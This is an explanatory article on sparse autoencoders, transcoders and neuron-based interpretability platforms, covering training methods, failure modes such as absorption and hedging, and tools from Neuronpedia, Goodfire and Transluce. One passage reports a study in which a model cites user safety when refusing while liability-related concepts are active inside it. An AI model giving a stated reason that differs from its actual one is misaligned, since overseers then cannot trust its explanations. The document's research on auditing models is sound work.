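# Sparse autoencoders and feature-based interpretability platforms: what they can and cannot reveal about a model's internals

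## What interpretability platforms offer and what they measure

An interpretability platform is software that records a neural network's internal activity as it runs, breaks that activity into units that people can describe in words, and lets a user change a unit and see how the output changes. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the network's rules by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. The finished weights have no labels, and mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what they compute. Its best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the internal activity of the first.

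### One sentence through a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. Given a prompt such as "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers.

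Each layer has two steps. An attention step moves information between positions, so the list at "is" can include information about Bryant from earlier in the sentence. A feed-forward step, called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each position separately. Each step reads the list and adds its result to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list at "is" into a probability for every possible next token, and "Sacramento" should have the highest probability.

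An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input position. In a language model, the position is a token. In an image model it is an image patch, and in a biology model it may be a DNA base. A neuron is one hidden unit in an MLP layer. It computes a single number from the residual stream and adds a fixed pattern back to the stream in proportion to that number. When the number is large, researchers say the neuron fires.

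A platform measures these numbers, and everything else it displays is either a calculation on them or somebody's interpretation of them. For the Bryant prompt, a recording at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B is a table with one row per token and 4,096 unlabeled columns.

### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

Neurons were the obvious place to look for recognisable concepts, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2012 onwards that matched single neurons to them. Researchers then found neurons that responded to unrelated things. The most famous, described in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models have similar neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows a neuron in Llama 3.1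 8B that adds the word "John" in two otherwise unrelated facts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically written description of when that neuron fires does not mention John.

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it fires on seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation became the superposition hypothesis, which is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A feature here is a property that the model represents and uses. If the model's internal state is a list of 4,096 numbers, a direction is a particular pattern across all of them. Only two directions on a sheet of paper can be at right angles to each other, but 4,096 dimensions have room for 4,096 such directions, and for far more if nearly right angles are good enough. Features that share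 the space this way interfere with one another, but only slightly as long as few of them are present at once. A single neuron would then respond to parts of many features, which would explain why the same neuron can fire on both cats and cars. This remains a hypothesis, and Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, now argues that the field misread the early evidence and that most neurons are readable after all.

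If superposition holds, reading an activation means identifying the few directions present in it. An SAE takes in an activation, switches on a small number of units from a very large set, and approximates the activation using only those units. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises heavy use of the units. Each unit, called a latent, has its own direction, and the full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. Training uses no information about what the latents mean, so people or other language models later examine the inputs on which a latent fires and propose a label. A latent is therefore only a candidate for a true feature, though much of the literature calls latents "features".

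*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, made the method famous. The team trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65 percent of the variation in the real ones. The latents cannot account for the rest, which is up to about a third. The team also checked whether its SAE had merely rediscovered the neurons. For 82 percent of the latents in a random sample, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3.

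### What the platforms let a user do

Training an SAE on a large model takes a lot of computation, so most people start with one someone else has trained. The largest public collection is on Neuronpedia, a free website that Johnny Lin started in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. Lin released the code in March 2025 (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*), so a research group can now run a private copy with its own model and data. In October 2026 the site listed about forty models, from GPT-2 Small to recent ones such as Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

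The basic object on Neuronpedia is the dashboard, a page about one latent. One dashboard has two automatic labels, "phrases related to surveillance and monitoring" and "instances of the word 'monitoring'". The latent raises the probability of "monitoring", "tracking" and "surveillance" as next words, and it fires on 0.020 percent of tokens, or one in 5,000. The labels are different hypotheses, because only the broader one implies that the latent fires on a passage about hidden cameras. A dashboard also depends on the sample of text used to compute it. For one SAE on layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 latents, Neuronpedia used 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would fire about three times in that sample.

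Besides reading dashboards, users can search more than 50 million latents and other directions, either by label text or by running a sentence through a model to see which ones fire. The site also offers steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations while it writes, to shift its behaviour. Programmers can do all of this through an API.

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of trained interpretability tools for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Anyone can browse it on Neuronpedia. It includes SAEs, which learn to reconstruct an activation, and transcoders, which are sparse networks that learn to approximate an MLP layer's output from its input. This makes transcoders useful for following a computation from layer to layer.

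Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced an open circuit-tracing library with an interactive display on Neuronpedia. Given a prompt, the library draws an attribution graph, a diagram of which units contributed to which others on the way to the output. The user can then change a unit's value and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Anthropic says the graphs "(partially) reveal" the model's steps. The first examples came from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and their graphs had units for the MLP layers but not for attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced graphs for Qwen3 1.7B that include units for attention as well.

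Goodfire's products have changed more than the public tools have. In December 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, a hosted service that let customers work with the latents of Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B without running either model themselves. Customers could steer with latents they chose, or describe the behavior they wanted and let an automatic mode pick the latents and strengths. They could also make steering conditional, for example by raising a refusal latent only when the system detected an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards. Goodfire also used latents for classification, sorting financial text by sentiment at 75 percent accuracy with three latents labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion".

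Goodfire ended that service, its SAE demo interface and API, in February 2026, according to a notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, though the SAE for Llama 3.3 70B is still on Neuronpedia. Its current product is Silico, which it offers to companies that train or fine-tune their own models. Goodfire advertises tools for decomposing a model into features, checking its internal representations for faults and tracing bad behaviour to a cause, with an AI agent to run experiments, and says that they work on "all types of AI models". Verdantix, a research firm, lists users in life sciences, robotics and language modelling. It also lists two versions of the software, a macOS download for individual researchers and an enterprise version for a team's own machines.

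Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes a different approach, using language models as the interpreters. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, along with the model that wrote them. A public toolkit called Observatory lets users search and steer with such descriptions. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) trains an assistant to answer questions about a model from its activations. The model under study usually cites the user's safety when it refuses a harmful request, but the assistant cites legal liability, and concepts related to liability are active inside the model. The natural language autoencoders that Neuronpedia added in May 2026 have a similar aim. Lin and Chanin (2026) describe them as models that translate activations directly into plain English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*,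 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and Ong (2026) provide them for one layer each of a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

### Who can look inside

All of these tools need the model's weights, or at least its activations. Llama, Gemma and Qwen come up so often because anyone can download their weights. A customer of a closed model sends text to a company's server and gets only text back. The activations stay on the server, and no platform can recover them from the reply. Ember's customers did not have the weights themselves, but Goodfire did, because Meta had published them.

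Templeton and colleagues could examine the internals of Claude 3 Sonnet because Anthropic owns it, but they withheld the model's size and left the units off some plots for commercial and safety reasons, and no outsider can rerun the experiments. Customers can instead study an open model and hope that the findings carry over, though it is hard to tell from outside how far they do. testingthewaters (2026), in the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, regrets that nobody can tell whether Goodfire's latest methods apply to labs' unpublished architectures, but guesses that some of the work would transfer.

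Outside analysts can still study a closed model's behaviour. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Transluce's Docent as a system for analysing the transcripts of AI agents, and it needs only those transcripts. Transluce used it to investigate why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the newer model ran out of time on 49 percent of attempts, compared with 29 percent for the older one. The diagnosis is useful, but it rests on behaviour alone, and Docent is not an interpretability tool in the same sense as the other platforms.

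### Four claims a finding can make

Findings about latents or neurons fall into four kinds, each harder to establish than the last. A mechanic who finds an unlabelled wire under the dashboard of a car whose wipers start by themselves in the rain could make the same four kinds of claim about the wire.

A *detection* claim is that a unit fires on X. It has two parts, that the unit fires only on X and that it fires on every instance of X. Templeton and colleagues tested the first part on a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 of the cases where it fired. The strong activations all matched the label well, while some weak ones were on other San Francisco landmarks. The second part was harder to test because nobody has an unbiased supply of every text about a concept. As a basic check, they confirmed that the latent fired on the opening of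 the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages.

A unit has *influence* if changing it changes the model's behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

The wire could pass both tests and still do nothing in normal driving. It might be a test lead soldered to the wiper motor, live whenever the motor runs and able to drive the motor if fed from a battery. To rule this out, the mechanic has to cut the wire during ordinary rain, see whether the wipers stop, and trace where the wire leads. *Mechanism* is the claim that the model normally computes with the unit. On the Bryant prompt, Templeton and colleagues set each active latent to zero in turn (ablation) and measured how far the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five latents with the largest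 effects related to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. When the prompt asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect, as expected. Only three of the ten most active latents on the original prompt were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, so strong activation is a poor guide to what the model uses. The team called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the procedure found no interesting intermediate steps.

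*Completeness* is the claim that nothing relevant was missed, and it is the hardest of the four to support. Even if cutting the wire stops the automatic wipers, the driver can still start them from the stalk, through a circuit the mechanic has never looked at. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough on request, yet the largest SAE had latents for only about 60 percent of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The team estimated that a dictionary would need around a billion working latents to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Several broader latents can also represent a concept together, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would for New York City. An auditor who searches a dictionary for a latent about deception and finds none has therefore learned rather little about whether the model can deceive.

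## Training a sparse autoencoder and where it goes wrong

Whether a dictionary has a latent for deception depends partly on choices made before training: which model and layer to record, which text to run through the model, how many latents to allow, and how many can fire at once. Changing any of these changes the whole dictionary. The dictionary also changes a surprising amount when only the random starting weights differ.

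### The training procedure

Training an SAE requires a model, a layer and a large amount of text. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran 500 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 2B, a common choice in SAE research, and recorded the residual stream at layer 12 of 26 as vectors of 2,304 numbers. They gave each SAE 73,728 latents, 32 times the number of dimensions, and trained at five L0 levels from 80 to 320, where L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one GPU.

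An SAE has two halves. The encoder converts an activation $x$ into a list of latent activations $f$, and the decoder converts $f$ into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the pattern that switches one latent on, and each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. The $b$ terms are constant offsets. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a latent is either off or on by some positive amount. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them again and again to lower the loss:

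$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The loss adds an L1 penalty to the squared error. This penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the latent activations, and it pushes most latents to zero.

After training, researchers check explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures), L0, and the number of dead latents, which never fire. They also replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the model and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. An SAE can score well on these measures and still learn a bad dictionary. On synthetic activations, Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four SAE designs captured about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features that generated the data.

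### How the variants enforce sparsity

The ReLU design with an L1 penalty is the oldest and simplest. Its main fault is shrinkage. The penalty grows with activation, so the loss is lowest when every active latent is a little weaker than it should be. Training could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving a latent's activation and doubling the length of its direction. Researchers prevented this by fixing every direction at length one.

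TopK replaces the sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps the $k$ largest latent activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the user chooses L0 exactly. However, this gives a comma as many latents as a technical term. TopK SAEs can also accumulate dead latents. The usual fix is an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reported that this left almost no dead latents by the end of training.

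BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of $n$ tokens, keeping the $n \times k$ largest activations, so one token can use more latents than another. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this limit, so a token's latents no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), BatchTopK gave better reconstruction than TopK on Gemma 2 2B at every $k$ tested.

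JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, setting values below it to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained these SAEs by penalizing L0 directly instead of using L1 as a proxy, which avoids shrinkage. However, the user can reach a particular L0 only by adjusting the penalty and retraining, which is awkward. In practice, JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform about equally well.

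Matryoshka SAEs change the reconstruction task and can use BatchTopK for sparsity. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes training several dictionaries of increasing size at once, each containing the one before. The first 128 latents might have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 512, and so on up to the full set. This pushes general concepts into the early latents and leaves the later ones for detail.

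### Transcoders

An SAE's latents describe what is in an activation and leave open how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder, but its target is the output of an MLP layer:

$$L = \|\hat{y} - \mathrm{MLP}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's output. Each latent pairs a pattern in the layer's input with a contribution to its output. A researcher can use the weights alone to calculate how strongly one latent could drive another in a later layer, by comparing the first latent's output direction with the second's input pattern. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

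Later comparisons favour transcoders more clearly. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) added a linear path alongside the latents, which lowered reconstruction error without hurting interpretability scores, and advised researchers to stop training SAEs on MLP outputs. That advice does not apply to SAEs on the residual stream, where there is no single layer to imitate. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two methods on a model whose MLP outputs are, by construction, sparse combinations of a fixed set of vectors. The transcoder did better on every metric in every configuration, even though it had to predict the MLP output without receiving it as input. The SAE could have learned the correct dictionary, but training for reconstruction alone was evidently not enough to find it.

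### Why the wrong dictionary can have the lower loss

Suppose the true features are three vectors of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart. An input that is the sum of the first two also has length one and points halfway between them.

If the penalty is 0.1 per unit of activation, an SAE that uses both true directions needs one unit of each, for a penalty of 0.2. With a spare latent that points along their sum, it needs only one unit of that latent, for a penalty of 0.1. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the merged latent has the lower loss, although no such feature went into the data. If the two features occur together often enough, training will move the spare latent to that merged direction.

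Shrinkage also occurs in this example. The merged latent's loss is lowest at an activation of 0.95, because raising it to 1 would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the squared error. TopK removes the shrinkage but not the merging, because with $k = 1$, either true direction alone leaves a squared error of at least 0.75, while the merged latent leaves none.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates the same problem with coloured shapes. Six latents can represent three colours and three shapes, with two latents active for each coloured shape. A larger dictionary can have a latent for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. A user who finds the "blue square" latent may conclude that the model has a concept of blue squares, when it may only have separate concepts of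 blue and square.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries tend to have several narrow latents where a smaller one had a single broad latent, which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an example in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2, where one latent fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". On a platform, a label search may then return several near-duplicates, but splitting does little harm as long as the user finds all the latents. It is more of a problem when no latent for the general concept remains. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a dictionary with separate latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation, which may be the category the model actually uses.

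Absorption is harder to notice. In a layer 3 SAE from the same collection, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". It detected these words with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of cases caught, and a perfect detector scores 1. But the latent did not fire on "short", which the model can spell. A latent for the word "short" fired instead.

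To find out where the spelling information had gone, the team trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise words starting with S from the model's activations. The "short" latent pointed only slightly in the probe's direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means a right angle. That was about a fifth of the main latent's alignment, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent usually did. Setting the "short" latent to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect vanished when the team removed the probe's direction from the latent before setting it to zero.

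A toy model shows why this happens. When its activations were built from four known features that fired independently, an SAE recovered all four. The setup was then changed so that one feature fired only when another was present, just as "short" always comes with "starts with S". The general feature's latent stayed off whenever the specific feature was on, and the specific feature's latent had a direction that combined both features. This let the SAE represent both with one active latent instead of two, with no loss of accuracy.

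Absorption occurred in every SAE the team tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts it, because it includes only cases where the main latent doesn't fire at all and a single other latent dominates. A latent's dashboard can look perfect despite these failures, because it shows only text on which the latent fired. A practical way to find them is to write a list of positive examples and check whether the latent fires on each. Anyone who wants to use a latent to detect deception should do this first.

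### Hedging and the number of active latents

Absorption gets worse with width, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that narrow dictionaries have a different problem. When an SAE has too few latents for all the features, and the features are correlated, each latent picks up parts of features that have no latent of their own.

Suppose one latent must cover a general feature, and a more specific feature is also present in a fifth of the cases where the general one occurs. If the latent always fires at the same strength and points exactly along the general feature, it misses the specific one, and the average squared error per firing is 0.20. Including a fifth of the specific feature in the latent reduces the error to 0.16. In the team's experiment with these proportions, the trained latent contained about a quarter as much of the specific feature as of the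 general one. When two features tended not to occur together, the latent for one contained a negative amount of the other.

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so the team looked for hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked whether the old latents lost part of the new latents' directions. As a control, they trained the original SAE on the same extra text without adding latents. Old latents changed most in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but some hedging remained even at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one case, the new latent was for CSS style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost the largest component along its direction was for "rel", the HTML attribute that often links to them.

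Setting L0 too low causes similar mixing even when the dictionary is large enough. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 known features, with 11 active on average, and trained SAEs with L0 at 5, 11 and 18. Only the SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built by hand from the true features and held to the same L0, so the wrong dictionary looks far better on the standard measure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum, so training that starts there will move away from it.

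Setting L0 too low does more damage than setting it too high, because it affects every latent, whereas many latents stay correct when L0 is too high. The SAE still learns the right features if L0 starts too high and gradually decreases during training, but if L0 starts too low and then increases, many latents remain wrong.

One way to check for a badly set L0 is to measure the average similarity between pairs of latent directions, because latents that share components resemble each other. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below roughly 200, and the latents also worked best for classification at about that level. Many public SAEs on Neuronpedia have an L0 under 100. The earlier first-letter study found the cleanest single-letter latents at a lower L0, between 25 and 100, but cautioned against treating that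 range as optimal. The similarity check requires training a series of SAEs, and it is better at detecting an L0 that is clearly too low than at choosing an exact value.

Both kinds of mixing cause much the same problems for a user: weak activations seem unrelated to the latent's label, and steering has side effects. In one paper's example, a latent for French poetry could contain a negative component for Harry Potter. Turning up that latent would push the model in a direction that may not match anything it has ever represented. A wider dictionary reduces hedging, and a higher L0 reduces the mixing caused by too few active latents.

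### Different runs, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the latents one to one to maximise overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. 42 percent of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of one SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

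Some latents found in only one of the two SAEs are easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its automatically generated label predicted its firing well. The closest match in the other SAE fired on fragments of longer, often non-English words, so an auditor using only that SAE would have no latent for the citations.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a more reassuring account. It reports that latents that reappear across seeds carry most of what matters for reconstruction and for the model's predictions, while the unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Groups of unstable latents also tend to cover the same small subspace of activation space from run to run, even though their individual directions differ. This makes the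 instability less alarming for the dictionary as a whole, but it is still a problem for any conclusion that depends on a single unstable latent.

Longer training raises the overlap, while having more latents, or more of them active at once, lowers it. L1-trained ReLU SAEs are more consistent than TopK ones. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64 percent of latents were stable at $k = 64$, 56 percent at $k = 128$ and almost none at $k = 256$. This seems to conflict with the advice to raise L0 to around 200, although the right value depends on the model and layer, and 256 may have been too high for this one.

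A platform normally displays one SAE per setting, so its dashboards can't show whether a latent would reappear in another training run. The direct test is to train a second SAE. A test that needs less compute may be coming. The crowding paper predicted stability from six statistics of a single run with an AUROC of 0.869, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Agreement between public SAEs can also mislead. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so the resemblance between neighbouring layers' latents may partly come from that shared start.

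### No single correct size

Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries converge on a final list of features as they grow. They used eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. A drop in error meant that the latent carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while a rise meant that it duplicated something the smaller dictionary already represented.

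Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Other latents were finer versions or combinations of ones already there. To see what the combinations were made of, the team trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of a large one, treating each direction as an activation. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts labelled with science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. The parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the directions.

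A larger dictionary captures concepts that a smaller one misses, but it also adds latents that combine several concepts. On a platform, the same sentence gets a different list of labels when the user switches from a 16,000-latent SAE to a 65,000-latent one, and neither list is definitive. The paper suggests trying several sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task. A finding that holds at only one size deserves suspicion.

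### The part that no latent explains

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that much of an SAE's reconstruction error, the part of an activation it fails to reconstruct, is systematic and does not shrink as the dictionary grows. Using public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, they tried to predict the error from the original activation with a linear formula. The formula explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variation in the error itself, depending on the SAE, and usually 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the error's size.

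The predictable part of the error seems to include features that the SAE has not learned yet, and it shrinks as the dictionary grows. In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, the rest stayed about the same size while dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude. New SAEs trained on this remainder alone reconstructed it poorly, and their latents were harder to interpret. Still, leaving it out worsened the model's next-word predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

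Larger SAEs also have high reconstruction error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. A user who can see the error for each token can therefore tell where the list of latents is less reliable, but a larger dictionary is unlikely to fix those tokens. Choosing latent activations by a slower search, instead of in one pass through the encoder, barely reduced the persistent part of the error. Predicting that part from the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model reduced it more.

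### Have the newer designs fixed it?

Matryoshka training is the best-tested remedy for absorption. If the first 128 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, a general latent has to fire on "short", because the specific latent that would otherwise replace it comes later in the list. But those 128 latents are effectively a very narrow SAE, so they hedge more. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance absorption against hedging by giving each smaller dictionary three quarters of the weight of the next larger one. Over ten seeds, this beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, including classification, though one measure of concept removal gave a conflicting result that they could not explain. They also found cases where no single weight removed both faults. *C²R* (2026) instead adds a penalty that pushes the SAE to use the same latents for the same feature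 across different inputs, and reports less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction.

*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) describes a method that lets the number of active latents (L0) vary with each input, adding latents until their combined size matches that of the activation. This removes a setting that users can get wrong. According to *Sparse but Wrong*, however, the resulting L0 tends to be much higher than most people would consider practical.

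Matching pursuit, the method of *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), selects latents one at a time. It takes the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. This encoder is more powerful than the usual single-step one, and its reconstructions are excellent. However, in *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested it on synthetic data with 16,384 known features and found that its latents matched those features poorly. When they packed the features more tightly, reconstruction improved but the latents got worse, which suggests that the encoder was using its extra power to exploit accidental overlaps between features.

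Matryoshka SAEs showed the opposite pattern in that test, with mediocre reconstruction but the best latents, which detected the true features with an F1 of about 0.88. Simple supervised probes on the same data averaged 0.974. Every feature in the benchmark was a linear direction by design, so nonlinear representations can't explain the gap.

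## Choosing between learned features and the model's own neurons

A user who doesn't want the problems of a trained dictionary can read the model's neurons instead. Neurons come with the model, so there is nothing to train, no random seed and no reconstruction error. For several years most researchers thought this approach wouldn't work. In October and November 2026, people at Goodfire and Anthropic published evidence that the neurons of current language models are much easier to read than the field had believed. Other researchers dispute how much that evidence proves.

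### The old case against neurons

Much of the case against using neurons dates from 2023. Anthropic studied a small one-layer transformer and scored its neurons for interpretability out of 14. As Cammarata recounts, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. One neuron, described in 新智元's Chinese news report *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Also in 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used a language model to describe neurons, and found about 1.7 percent of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

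Learned dictionaries looked much better than neurons. Anthropic broke its model's 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents. *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reported that activating a latent changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways and that the latents were largely universal between models. The claim of universality now looks too strong, since Paulo and Belrose later found that two dictionaries trained on the same model shared only 42 percent of their latents.

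Shone and Dunlap summarize three objections to using neurons. A single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs, a concept's representation can change from one layer to the next, and a single fact seems to involve many neurons.

These observations do not prove superposition, because neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, this can also happen when the features are at right angles to each other but are not aligned with the neurons. The network then has enough dimensions for every feature, but its neurons are still hard to interpret.

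Some earlier comparisons were also biased against neurons because they compared SAE latents with the output of an MLP layer instead of the activations of its neurons, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. When they used the neuron activations and a better method for choosing neurons, circuits built from neurons were about as small as circuits built from latents. They attribute this to the layer's nonlinear function, which is applied to each neuron separately but not to the layer's output, and so encourages features to line up with neurons during training.

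### Cammarata's second look at the vision evidence

Cammarata's essay begins with InceptionV1, the image classifier that supplied the best-known polysemantic neurons. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and the fronts of cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. He also withdraws an example of superposition that he found with Chris Olah in 2019. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread across a set of unrelated dog neurons in a way that later neurons could recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with that structure.

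InceptionV1's last layer was the hardest part to account for, because almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. For example, one neuron in a small network might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network would have several neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons causes mixing, the smaller networks should instead have put more unrelated things into each neuron.

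This is good evidence that the mess in InceptionV1 came from its architecture. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more than an image classifier. Cammarata also calls the essay an informal working hypothesis.

### Where the 90 percent comes from

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron in such a model can take positive or negative values, and these two poles may respond to different things. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

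The figure depends heavily on how one counts. A neuron with two unrelated poles counts as two clean units instead of one messy one. Whether a neuron has "one main job" is also a judgement. Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that grow offshoots during training. One neuron began as a detector for the letters "iy", then also responded to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear together. Someone who saw only the finished neuron could reasonably call those inputs unrelated. Weak activations make the judgement harder. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected to him.

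Cammarata acknowledges all this and asks readers to treat the number as a rough indication. The change from 1.7 percent in 2023 to 90 percent in 2026 does not measure progress on one scale, because the models, the tools and the definition of success all changed.

### How Goodfire tested its descriptions

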